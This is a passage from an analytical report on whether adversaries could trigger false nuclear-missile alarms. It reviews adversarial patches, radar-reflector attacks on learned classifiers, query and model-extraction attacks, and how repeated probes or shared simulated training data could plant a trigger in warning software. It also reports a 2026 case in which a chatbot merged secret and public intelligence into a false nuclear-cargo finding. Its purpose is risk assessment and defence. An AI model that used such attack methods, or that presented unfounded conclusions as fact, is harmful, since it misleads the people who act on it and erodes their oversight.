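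The attack succeeded far more often when the pattern had to work in only one picture. The team designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 simulated pictures, and all 24 succeeded. A single pattern designed for all the vehicles and views succeeded in 42 per cent of the same pictures. An instigator would therefore benefit greatly from knowing exactly where the camera would be. However, the result for the separate patterns is a best case, because the team tested each one on the picture it was made for.

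The researchers then put printed decals on two model cars and took 24 pairs of photographs. They found no sign that the attack worked. With so few pairs, however, the true success rate could still have been as high as 13.3 per cent. The simulation had predicted only 12.1 per cent, so the test could not show whether the attack was weak or useless.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success with full-sized printed patterns and complete knowledge of the detector. In the digital test, patterns laid around a vehicle worked best and cut the detector's confidence by about 86 per cent. In the physical test, a pattern on the roof worked better and cut confidence by roughly 66 to 80 per cent, so an attacker who relied on the digital test would have chosen the less effective placement.

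Both results agree with the earlier *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). According to Shrestha and colleagues' summary, that paper concluded that such attacks are much harder to carry out in realistic conditions than previous work had suggested, and that the real threat may be smaller.

One minor result bears on whether an attack can make a vehicle appear where there is none. Shrestha and colleagues tried a version of the attack that rewarded any mistake anywhere in the picture. It raised the share of background that the program labelled as vehicle from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. The effect is small, but the researchers were not trying to create a vehicle in a chosen place, so we can infer little from it about what a dedicated attack could do.

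### Radar images: imitating a pattern of echoes

Synthetic aperture radar makes images through cloud and darkness by combining echoes collected as a satellite or aircraft moves. The images consist largely of bright points where surfaces return a strong echo, and people find them hard to read. Military users are therefore more likely to rely on software to interpret them, and attackers have less need to make the deception look natural.

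In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated placing radar reflectors on and near military vehicles to make a learned program misidentify the vehicles from any radar viewing direction. The program was wrong in 69.1 per cent of cases with four reflectors in calculated positions, compared with 7.4 per cent when reflectors were placed at random but covered the same directions.

This comparison is the clearest measurement in these experiments of how much a learned classifier's errors can add to an attack. Both versions put bright false echoes in the image, so the difference of more than 60 percentage points came from the design. A conventional recognition program might also have weaknesses that a well-chosen arrangement could exploit, but the researchers did not test one.

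When the simulated attackers knew the exact viewing angle, they fooled the program in up to 99.2 per cent of cases. That figure overstates the attack's success, because the team tested each arrangement on the same image used to design it. The simulation also left out radar shadows and some reflections between the vehicle and the reflectors, and it assumed that an attacker could position everything precisely. Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has yet demonstrated this type of attack on a physical radar.

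It was also an attack on how the system labels an object, since a real vehicle was present throughout. Armed forces have long used reflectors to create false targets on radar, and these decoys work on conventional detectors because the echoes are real.

### Where learned software made a difference

The main experiments divide fairly sharply according to the kind of software that the researchers deceived.

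| Experiment | Sensor | Effect | Setting | Software deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and colleagues | Radar | Creation and hiding | Physical prototype | Conventional |
| Sato and colleagues | Lidar | Creation | Test road | Conventional |
| Sato and colleagues | Lidar | Hiding | Test road | Learned and conventional |
| *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* | Infrared | Hiding | Physical | Learned |
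| Woo and Lee | Overhead photographs | Hiding | Physical | Learned |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Overhead photographs | Hiding | Simulation and model cars | Learned |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Radar images | Wrong label | Simulation | Learned |

Both physical attacks that created false objects used spoofing and would have been possible before modern machine learning. The attacks that depended on a learned program's errors hid or mislabelled real objects. So far, the physical evidence that an attacker can create a false object is much stronger for forged signals than for adversarial signatures.

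This may reflect what researchers chose to study. A fair comparison would send the same false signals to a learned detector and a conventional one and count how often each reported an object. None of these experiments made that comparison for a creation attack. A learned detector might detect small flaws in a forged echo that a simple threshold would miss, which would make it harder to spoof.

### From a test road to a missile launch

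Researchers work on car sensors largely because they can buy them, unlike early-warning radars. Armed forces that test their own warning sensors would have good reason to keep the results secret, so the lack of published successes is weak evidence that these sensors are safe. In the 1960s, long before anyone connected a radar to a neural network, the CIA's ghost aircraft showed that spoofing can deceive a military radar.

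A false missile launch should still be much harder to create than a false wall. The satellites in the highest orbits watch for plumes from about 36,000 kilometres away, more than 300,000 times the longest distance in the lidar tests. A heat source on the ground would have to be extremely powerful to look like a large rocket from there. It would also have to match the plume in each infrared band the satellite measures, because burning rocket fuel and burning trees give off different mixtures of wavelengths.

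The source would then have to move like a missile. A long-range missile climbs above most of the atmosphere within a few minutes and reaches about 7 kilometres a second. A fire stays where it is. A row of fires lit one after another might imitate movement across the ground, but it could not gain height.

A second satellite can help distinguish a rocket in flight from a fire on the ground. If two satellites on opposite sides of a rocket each look down at an angle of 45 degrees, a rocket 100 kilometres up appears in front of a different point on the ground from each, about 100 kilometres beyond the rocket. A fire on the ground appears in the same place from both. A deception would therefore have to produce a different image for each satellite, with both images consistent with the same rocket.

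Distance is less of an obstacle for radar spoofing. A real echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance because the signal travels out and back, while a false echo travels only one way and weakens with the square. A fairly weak transmitter can therefore imitate the echo of a distant object. A range error of 10 metres would also matter little in a flight of 10,000 kilometres.

A false missile would need a much more accurate and consistent direction than a false car. An error of 2.67 degrees, the average in Xiao and colleagues' simulation, shifts a false car by less than 5 metres at a distance of 100 metres, but it would shift a false missile by about 140 kilometres at 3,000 kilometres. If the error changed from one measurement to the next, the false missile would seem to jump around. After the missile's engines stop, a real warhead above the atmosphere follows a smooth path set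 almost entirely by gravity, and software can check each new measurement against that path. A second radar elsewhere would measure different distances and angles, and the false echoes would have to match those too.

These obstacles apply to an attacker who has to deceive the sensors themselves. An intruder who altered the data after the sensors recorded it would avoid most of the physical obstacles, but would need access to protected military networks.

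The most convincing decoy would be a real rocket. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin before officers concluded that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The alarm was accidental. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. An instigator who used a real rocket to cause such an alarm deliberately would not need to fake heat or speed to fool a classifier, but the same sensors would record where the rocket came from.

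## What can an adversary learn by probing in peacetime?

In the early 1960s the CIA made false aircraft appear on Soviet radar screens to find out how small a target the operators could see. This operation, Project PALLADIUM, is the best-documented case of *probing*, which means provoking a system in peacetime to learn what it detects from how it reacts. An instigator who may get only one chance to cause a false alarm would have good reason to probe first.

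Most of the public detail comes from Eugene Poteat, the engineer who devised the scheme and later had to answer the White House's question about the Gulf of Tonkin. The fuller of his two accounts, Poteat (2014) in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, is a memoir published about fifty years after the events, so the details depend on his memory.

### Ghost aircraft over Cuba

The CIA was developing a spy plane, OXCART, that was supposed to be invisible to Soviet radar. President Eisenhower would not allow it over the Soviet Union unless the agency could prove that it was. The CIA needed to know the radars' power and coverage, the sensitivity of their receivers and the skill of their operators. American aircraft could measure power and coverage by flying past with recording equipment. The CIA could learn about the receivers and operators only by giving the radars something to detect and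 finding out whether the operators saw it.

Some probes involved no deception. In one, an American reconnaissance aircraft over the Sea of Japan abruptly descended 5,000 feet and climbed back. A listening station intercepted the Soviet report of the change, and analysts learned from it that the radar could measure altitude.

For PALLADIUM, Poteat's team picked up a radar's signal and sent it back with a changing delay, so that a false aircraft moved across the screen. They could choose its size, speed and path. Poteat writes that "the real trick" was to find out which false aircraft the operators saw. The team eventually found Soviet communications links that carried the tracking reports. According to Poteat's earlier memoir, the National Security Agency could follow them in real time.

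The operation he describes most fully took place during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The CIA wanted to measure the sensitivity of the radar that guided the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile that Soviet crews had in Cuba. A Navy destroyer carrying the PALLADIUM equipment stayed out of sight of the radars near Havana, with only its antenna above the horizon. The team made a false American fighter appear on the radars, seemingly about to fly over Cuba. A submarine had meanwhile slipped into Havana Bay, where it was to surface and release balloons carrying metal spheres of different, precisely known sizes into the path of the false fighter.

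The team expected the early-warning radar operators to report the intruder. The missile crews would then switch on their own radar and prepare to fire. While tracking the fighter, the crews would also see some of the spheres and report them. Russian and Spanish linguists on the destroyer were listening for these reports. The smallest sphere the crews mentioned would show the smallest aircraft they could track.

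Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian freighter the day before, so the Americans thought an attack on their own ship was quite possible. During the operation, Cuban fighters took off to intercept the ghost, and the team kept it just ahead of them. Then the listeners heard a pilot tell his controllers that he had the intruder in sight and was about to shoot it down. Poteat nodded to the engineer at the controls, who switched the system off.

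Poteat's group at the CIA found that the radars were excellent and the operators skilled, and concluded that the Soviets would detect OXCART as soon as it came over the horizon. The measurements also showed how small a future stealth aircraft's radar echo would have to be.

If the memoir is accurate, a pilot reported seeing an aircraft that did not exist. He may have seen a balloon or another fighter, but his controllers had told him where to look and what to expect. A pilot sent to check a radar track is therefore a less independent witness than he appears. Although the CIA wanted only to take a measurement, armed pilots chased a fake American intruder during the Cuban missile crisis.

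### Querying a classifier

A *query attack* on a classifier works in much the same way. The attacker chooses an input, observes the classifier's output and uses it to choose the next input, which gradually reveals the decision boundary.

An attacker can locate a single detection threshold in very few trials. Suppose the weakest echo a radar can detect is somewhere between 0 and 10 on some scale. The attacker first tries an echo of 5. If the operators see it, the attacker tries 2.5, and if they don't, 7.5. Each trial halves the remaining range, so ten trials narrow it to about one part in a thousand. Releasing ten spheres at once is quicker but coarser, because ten fixed sizes divide the range into only eleven parts.

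Mistaken answers make the search less reliable. If operators answer wrongly one time in ten, the chance that ten answers are all correct is 35 per cent. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to about 92 per cent, but requires 50 trials. The number needed in practice would probably be higher, because operators make most of their mistakes near the boundary, where a blip is barely visible.

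The number of trials also grows with the number of input variables. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, and fixing one number to one part in a thousand takes about ten bits. Mapping the whole boundary of a linear classifier that precisely would therefore take at least 400 answers with 40 variables and at least 10,000 with 1,000 variables. A curved boundary would usually take more. But an attacker needs only one input on the wrong side of the boundary.

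### What published attacks cost

In a *decision-based* attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's chosen category, without a confidence score. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on image classifiers. Much as an instigator would, they aimed to alter a picture slightly so that the classifier put it in one particular wrong category. For each attack they also had one genuine picture from that category. The table shows their method's success rates in per cent.

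| Image set | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.4 | 31.3 | 69.5 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 21.6 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet | 17.1 | 24.6 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10, model trained on adversarial examples | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

When the attack succeeded on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, it typically took about 1,300 queries. The ImageNet results look better by comparison than they should, because the attackers could change each pixel nearly seven times as much. Training on adversarial examples was a strong defence here, at least up to 5,000 queries.

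More examples of the target category also helped. Yuan and colleagues raised their success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries from 40.2 to 77.4 per cent by using 30 genuine pictures instead of one. A state that has recorded its own missile launches would have such examples.

An attacker can also use the answers to train a surrogate model, which researchers call *model extraction* or model stealing. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) distinguishes stealing a valuable model from reconnaissance, in which the copy is used to prepare other attacks. Its method limits the number of queries, partly to avoid notice. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers. The attacks used from fewer than 10,000 to more than a million queries, but their conditions differed so much that only a small fraction are comparable.

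How well an attacker can copy a model by querying it depends heavily on the difficulty of the model's task. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) allowed attackers 102,400 queries and showed them only the category the model chose. For handwritten digits, the attacker's copy agreed with an ordinary neural network on about 90 per cent of test images after 800 queries. For CIFAR-10, four methods reached 23 to 31 per cent agreement after using all 102,400 queries.

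A surrogate can be unreliable for testing attacks even when it agrees closely with the original. The best copy of the digit-reader agreed with it on 98 per cent of test images, but when Moshruba and Parsa used that copy to design adversarial examples meant to produce a particular wrong digit, only half worked on the original.

Even an inaccurate surrogate is useful, because the attacker can use its gradient to find promising changes to an input and spend queries on testing those. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried this on CLIP, a widely used image-recognition model, in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. With two publicly available models as surrogates, their method made CLIP misclassify 48.7 per cent of images within 2,000 queries. Without surrogates, it reached 30.7 per cent after 10,000.

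Any wrong answer counted as a success in that test. When Xu and colleagues tried to make another network choose a particular wrong category, the surrogates reduced the average size of the change needed by a third after 2,000 queries, but by only 3 per cent after 20,000. The surrogates helped most when there were few trials, as there would be for an instigator.

The CIA had something similar to a surrogate in 1962. It had already measured the radars' power and coverage, so it could calculate what size of aircraft each ghost represented and had much less to find out by trial.

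### Why a warning system is harder to query

According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a model thief needs a system that answers queries, a way to produce valid inputs, enough queries, answers the thief can see, and a computer to train the copy. A missile-warning system provides very little of this, whereas a commercial image-recognition service provides almost all of it to anyone with an account.

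An adversary may have to use an aircraft, a ship or a rocket for each query to a warning system. At three queries a week, ten would take less than a month. The 1,300 queries of a typical successful attack on a CIFAR-10 image classifier would take more than eight years, and 102,400 queries would take more than six centuries.

The warning system's responses to a probe are also hard to observe. Air-defence crews switch on radars, talk by radio and send up fighters, all of which an adversary can detect. An infrared satellite only receives radiation, so it doesn't visibly change when it detects a hot spot. Operators in Colorado can then dismiss a false track without anyone outside knowing. Only an alarm that passed several checks would cause a visible reaction, such as a higher state of alert, and that reaction could come late or have another cause.

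The adversary learns even less if it sees no reaction. The sensor may have missed the probe, the classifier may have rejected it, an officer may have recognised it as a probe, or the state may have hidden its reaction.

Random variation in a system's outputs makes probing harder still. Moshruba and Parsa also attacked a *spiking* neural network, which turns each image into random pulses and can therefore give different outputs for the same image. Only 15 per cent of the adversarial examples designed on the best digit surrogate worked against this network, compared with 50 per cent against the ordinary one. With another attack, submitting each image five times and keeping the most common output removed this protection. Repeating a query five times is easy on a computer but expensive if each query requires a flight.

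Engineers may also retrain the classifier between probes, after which the earlier results no longer show where its decision boundary lies. A series of similar unexplained tracks could lead officers to ask who is causing them. The ghost over Cuba disappeared just as a pilot prepared to fire at it, which a real aircraft would not do.

Probing therefore looks practical for learning simple things, such as how weak an echo a radar can detect or how quickly fighters take off. Mapping a learned missile classifier from outside looks infeasible unless the adversary also has a very good surrogate model, an informant or access to the network.

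### When a probe looks like an attack

Even simple probing has been dangerous. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study of the Soviet fear of war in the early 1980s, reports that the United States flew at least 10,000 reconnaissance missions along Soviet and Chinese borders in the years before satellites. Many were "ferret" flights, meant to locate radars and the gaps between them, and they revealed that the Soviet Union had no early-warning radars along its northern borders until the early 1960s. The United States lost at least 30 aircraft. In 1970 it stopped flying into foreign airspace to provoke reactions, after North Korea shot down a Navy plane and a Pentagon study found that the risk outweighed the gain.

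A new series of probes began in February 1981, soon after President Reagan took office. Bombers flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on. Squadrons headed straight for Soviet airspace and turned away at the last minute. Sometimes there were several flights in a week, then none for a few weeks, then more. Fischer took these details from interviews in a 1994 book by Peter Schweizer. He considered the book's main thesis controversial but noted that hardly anyone had challenged its description of the flights.

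American naval operations in the early 1980s were meant largely to keep Soviet leaders guessing, but also to find gaps in the Soviet warning system. In August and September 1981, a fleet of 83 American and allied ships used radio silence, jamming and false radar signals to pass undetected between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In April 1983, during a large exercise in the Pacific, Navy aircraft practised a bombing run over Zelenny, a small Soviet-held island that Japan also claims. The chief of naval operations told Congress that the Soviets were "as naked as a jaybird" in that region.

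The Soviet Union protested, and within days two of its aircraft entered American airspace over an island off Alaska, according to diplomatic records described by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington. The American flights "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did," according to a National Security Agency history that the Archive also quotes.

In spring 1981 the KGB launched RYAN, a worldwide search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Fischer suggests, mainly because of the timing, that the probes may have helped prompt it. On 25 March 1981, about six weeks after the first flights, the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, told officers that they must not miss preparations for a nuclear strike. But the East German spymaster Markus Wolf remembered Andropov talking gloomily about nuclear war in February 1980, a year before the flights began, so the probes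 probably strengthened an existing fear.

The evidence is better for the Soviet Far East. Brian Morra, a former American intelligence officer who witnessed part of the crisis in Japan, writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Soviets fired air-defence officers for failing to respond to the overflight of the islands. Units there stayed on hair-trigger alert all summer because no colonel wanted to miss the next intruder. In July, Air Force intelligence warned that even a civilian airliner would be in danger. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board.

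American intelligence agencies later agreed that the Soviets probably did not know the airliner was a civilian aircraft. Besides the overflight, the causes included the airliner being far off its route and, by some accounts, several broken Soviet radars. But Air Force intelligence had predicted the danger from the heightened alert weeks before, so the connection was not drawn only in hindsight.

Few American analysts could see the wider risk, because only a small circle in the White House and the Pentagon knew about the probes. A former official recalled that nobody wrote anything down about them. A joint intelligence estimate in 1984 treated the Soviet war scare mainly as propaganda. Its drafters suspected that American exercises might have played a part, but nobody had compared the two sides' movements in detail.

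A probe shows how a system would react to an attack only if it resembles one, so the most informative probes are also the most frightening. In November 1983 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, complained that NATO exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment" for aggression. He had political reasons to say so, but any officer watching a squadron approach faces the same problem until it turns back.

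### Are the drones over NATO probes?

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and allied fighters shot some of them down. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, concluded that Russia had tried to test NATO without starting a war, partly because the drones carried no explosives. Russia said it had not aimed at targets in Poland.

In July 2026 the Financial Times, in an article translated by the Russian site InoSMI, counted about 150 drone violations of European airspace in the preceding months. The headline described a Russian campaign to find gaps in NATO's air defences. Vigil Consilium's *Is the pattern of entries into allied sovereign airspace changing in kind* (2026), a running review of confirmed cases, recorded a shift in the pattern in October.

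*From Drones to Limited Incursions* (The Intellectualist, 2026) summarises reports by the Wall Street Journal and CBS News in which American officials said that President Putin may be increasingly willing to test NATO, including on its own territory. The officials were judging what Putin might risk next, so their statements are not evidence that Russia sent the earlier drones to collect information.

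A large number of incursions doesn't by itself show that an adversary is searching for gaps, because a nearby war in which both sides launch huge numbers of drones would also produce many. The Hague Insider's *NATO intercepts more drones over Europe* (2026) points out that Ukrainian drones end up over NATO countries too, and Ukraine has no obvious reason to probe its supporters.

The drones' cargo is also an unreliable guide to their purpose. Sikorski took the lack of explosives as a sign of a test. A year later, Lithuania reported finding explosives on a Russian drone that NATO jets had shot down, according to *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe* (Nerozzi, 2026). That drone could have been a stray weapon, an attack or a bolder test.

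The evidence of probing would be stronger if a Russian aircraft or ship were regularly in position to record NATO's radars during incursions, just as the CIA needed listeners in place when PALLADIUM's ghost aircraft appeared. It would also be stronger if the drones changed their routes whenever NATO closed a gap.

Russia can learn from a drone incursion, even an accidental one, by observing how long fighters take to arrive, which countries fire and which only protest. According to European Pravda, NATO said in June 2026 that it was strong enough to defend its territory despite minor drone incidents. That may well be true, but it doesn't address what Russia learns from them. Such incidents can teach Russia about air defence and political will, though a slow drone reveals very little about how a satellite would classify a missile launch.

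### What repeated alarms teach

Probing can also change the system it tests. Suppose officers have seen 20 alarms of a certain kind, all harmless. A simple statistical rule that assumes no prior knowledge puts the chance that the next one is real at 1 in 22, down from 1 in 2 before the first. It is reasonable for an officer to take the twenty-first alarm less seriously, unless an adversary staged the first 20 to make officers discount it.

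In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its readiness after signs of an Egyptian attack that did not come, and it then reacted too slowly to similar signs before the real attack in October. Soviet commanders in the Far East were instead quicker to act in 1983, because they had seen colleagues lose their jobs for doing nothing. Whether repeated probes make officers complacent or jumpy may therefore depend largely on which mistake their superiors punish.

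Repeated probes could also make a learned classifier less likely to recognise a real attack. Engineers who added a recorded probe to its training data would correctly label it "not an attack". Suppose the training data contain ten events of a certain type, five of them real attacks and five harmless. A classifier that follows these proportions would give a new event of that type a 50 per cent chance of being an attack. If an adversary sends 45 harmless probes that look the same and the engineers add them to the data, the figure falls to 9 per cent, without the adversary having to break into a computer or falsify a label.

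This is an inference from how training works, and there seems to be no public case of it in a warning system. The effect would matter most where real examples are scarce, as they are for large nuclear attacks. Engineers could limit it by excluding suspected probes from the training data or giving them less weight, but they would first have to recognise the probes.

Complacency among officers would help a state that planned a real attack and wanted the warning system to miss it, but it would hinder an instigator, who needs officers to believe a false alarm. Each rehearsal would show the instigator more about what the system accepts, but might also make officers less likely to believe the final deception.

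## Would an induced alarm survive the checks and lead to a decision to fire?

The way officers stopped past accidental alarms gives the best available idea of what an instigator would have to defeat.

### How officers stopped the accidental alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020. NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack. Its officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which showed no launches. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1981 that test data had got into the live warning system by mistake.

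The data came from an exercise, so they showed a large attack that planners had tried to make realistic. In that respect, this alarm was closer to a deliberate deception than most accidents are. An intruder who planted the same data would have produced the same convincing display, but officers would still have exposed it by checking the sensors. To defeat that check, the intruder would also have had to falsify the sensors' reports.

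A 46-cent chip in a NORAD computer apparently caused the false alarms of June 1980, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. On 3 June, screens at American command posts showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980* says this bizarre sequence alerted operators to the fault. The president's emergency command aircraft had taxied into position for take-off. Officers called off the precautions because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual, and they did the same when the fault recurred three days later.

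NORAD's computer continually tested its lines to other command posts by sending them messages in the format of an attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros. The GAO reported that engineers then changed the format of the test messages and added error checks on outgoing ones. Such checks catch messages garbled by a fault, but are much less useful against an intruder who can send a well-formed message with believable numbers.

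In September 1983 the error arose in the sensors themselves, when Soviet satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as missile plumes. Radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because real missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm anyway. He thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. The radars later detected nothing.

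An instigator could have defeated Petrov's first argument, that the attack was too small to be real, by making it look bigger. Petrov would still have distrusted the satellites, and the radars would still have provided a check if his superiors had waited for them.

The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was real, so a second kind of sensor would have confirmed the launch. Russian officers tracked the rocket until they could see that it would come down outside Russia. American officers had used the same check in March 1980, after the Soviet Union launched two missiles from the Kuril Islands. According to a White House memorandum in the National Security Archive, the first estimate of where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Bomber forces changed their readiness and the emergency command aircraft began to roll. Officers ended the alert five minutes later, after calculating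 that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

This check would be hard to defeat with a rocket. If the rocket keeps heading for the warned state, the alarm is no longer false, and if it is heading elsewhere, it causes only a few minutes of fear. Forged radar tracks could in principle follow any path the instigator chose, but they would have to stay consistent with everything the other sensors recorded.

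People dispute how close these alarms came to causing a launch. American officers could call a series of conferences, each more serious than the last, and the president would normally join only the final one, the Missile Attack Conference. An opinion column on the defence website Warrior Maven argues that people have greatly exaggerated the danger. It relies on the finding that officers had never called a Missile Attack Conference, which it attributes to a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

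This is good evidence that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 stopped well short of a launch order, but they still worried the people in charge. After the 1980 alarms, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote to President Carter, "I consider the situation to be very serious." The precautions also began before officers had finished checking, and in a crisis the Soviet Union might have noticed them and reacted. Kahn feared this sequence of reactions, which could happen even if nobody believed the alarm for long.

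Finding the cause of an alarm took far longer than deciding how to respond. NORAD's review board spent four months on the 1979 alarm, according to its report in the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* notes that the Pentagon's investigator said his team never managed to reproduce the failure. A government that suspected deception would therefore have to act long before it could confirm the suspicion.

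### How much is a double alarm worth?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that suspicion matters. In this invented example, a warning system has two independent sensors. Each detects a real attack with probability 0.99 and raises a false alarm by chance on one day in 1,000.

Suppose the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in a million. The chance that an attack happens and both sensors report it is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.98 in a million. The chance that both sensors give a false alarm on the same day is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. The two explanations are almost equally likely, so a double alarm has about a 50 per cent chance of being real.

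Now add a chance of 1 in 10,000 that someone deceives both sensors that day. Deception is then a hundred times more likely than a double error, and the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 1 per cent. In general, if p is the chance of an attack and d the chance of a successful deception,

P(real | both sensors report) ≈ 0.98p / [0.98p + (1 − p)(d + 0.000001)]

The same formula gives the results for a crisis in which the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000.

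| Chance of deception that day | Alarm is real, quiet day | Alarm is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 90.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49.5% |

An instigator is far more likely to succeed in a crisis. On a quiet day, even a slight suspicion of deception is enough to discredit the alarm, but in the crisis the alarm is still 91 per cent likely to be real given the same suspicion. In the earlier example based on Schelling's argument, the government with vulnerable forces would strike at that probability, but the one with survivable forces would not.

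Suspecting deception can also lead a government to dismiss a real attack. If it puts the chance of deception at 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, it has to treat a double alarm as equally likely to be real or false. A state planning an attack would therefore benefit if its enemy expected deception.

No government can measure the chance of deception, because there are no confirmed cases to count. Two advisers could agree about the sensors and the enemy but disagree about whether the chance of deception is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The first would tell the president that the alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real, and the second would say 50 per cent. The chance of deception presumably also rises in a crisis, so an estimate made in quiet times would make a crisis alarm look more trustworthy than it is.

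### When two sensors share a weakness

Even without an instigator, the example depends on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that affects both. Each sensor still gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, but both now do so together on about one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often as before. A double alarm on the quiet day is then only about 1 per cent likely to be real. Storms in the Gulf of Tonkin may have affected the destroyers' radar and sonar in this way.

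Dual phenomenology is meant to prevent this, but the separation between the two sensors can be undone by a *fusion model*, a program that combines the infrared and radar data into a single answer. If officers see only that answer, an instigator has to fool one program instead of two sensors. If the program has learned that a bright plume is nearly always followed by a radar track, it may give a high score to a strong infrared signal even when the radar evidence is poor. The screen would then show a confirmed attack although only one sensor had supplied the evidence.

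Separate classifiers can share a weakness too, if engineers train them on the same data. Engineers might label old radar tracks as real or false by checking whether a satellite reported a launch at the time. Any mistakes in the satellite reports would then carry over to the radar classifier. Because real recordings are lacking, engineers might also train the radar and satellite classifiers on the same simulated nuclear attack. Both could then classify an input that resembled the simulation as an attack, and anyone who tampered with the simulated data could plant the same trigger in both.

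These are inferences about how such software would behave, and no public evidence shows that any state has linked its nuclear warning sensors in this way. The alert system the Pentagon requested in September 2026 would merge data similarly but is not specifically for nuclear warning. In 1979 and 1980, officers could disprove the computers' output because they could still check the sensors separately.

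### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a case from the war with Iran in which software merged sources before anyone had checked them. An American special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, a format that military officials trust, and circulated it.

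American forces were preparing to intercept the ship, with military aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

The second remark is one person's opinion, and China might only have protested. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not reply to its questions. Later coverage, such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeated CNN's account without independently confirming it.

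Nobody is known to have deceived the chatbot, so this was an accident. It is still better evidence than Johnson's fictional scenarios that a false report can bring one nuclear power close to using force against another. The mistake survived because the finished report did not show that its two kinds of intelligence had passed through a single program, so readers had no reason to treat the conclusion as a chatbot's guess.

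As in 1979, the check that worked was going back to the original evidence. Officials did this only at the last moment, even though a ship moves slowly, so nobody had to decide within minutes. Lillis and Cohen also found that the American government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce.

### Do people question the machine?

Several of CNN's sources thought that young analysts were especially likely to trust AI tools uncritically. Psychologists call such uncritical trust in machines *automation bias*. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, argues that keeping a human in the loop does not remove the bias. People who share a monitoring task with a machine tend to make less effort, much as they do when they share a task with other people. They may also overlook or dismiss information that contradicts the machine.

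In one experiment Johnson cites, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students simulated flying tasks, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed only about 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, whereas students without it noticed 97 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

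The 65 per cent figure is more relevant to induced alarms because it measures how often people acted on something that was not happening. But the students had little experience and little to lose. More encouragingly, Johnson notes that in this research, people who had been warned about automation bias and trained to resist it made fewer errors of some kinds.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) used a task closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew more. A short course on AI might therefore do more harm than good if it gives officers confidence without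 much understanding.

These participants were civilians too. The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that sent false missile tracks to serving warning officers and counted how many they accepted, but none seems to have been published. The officers' daily work should make them less trusting than students, because nearly all the tracks they see are false. They could become more trusting if the planned filter works well, since Johnson reports that people trust machines more as the machines become more reliable, and may keep trusting them when evidence suggests a mistake.

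### Is a human decision enough?

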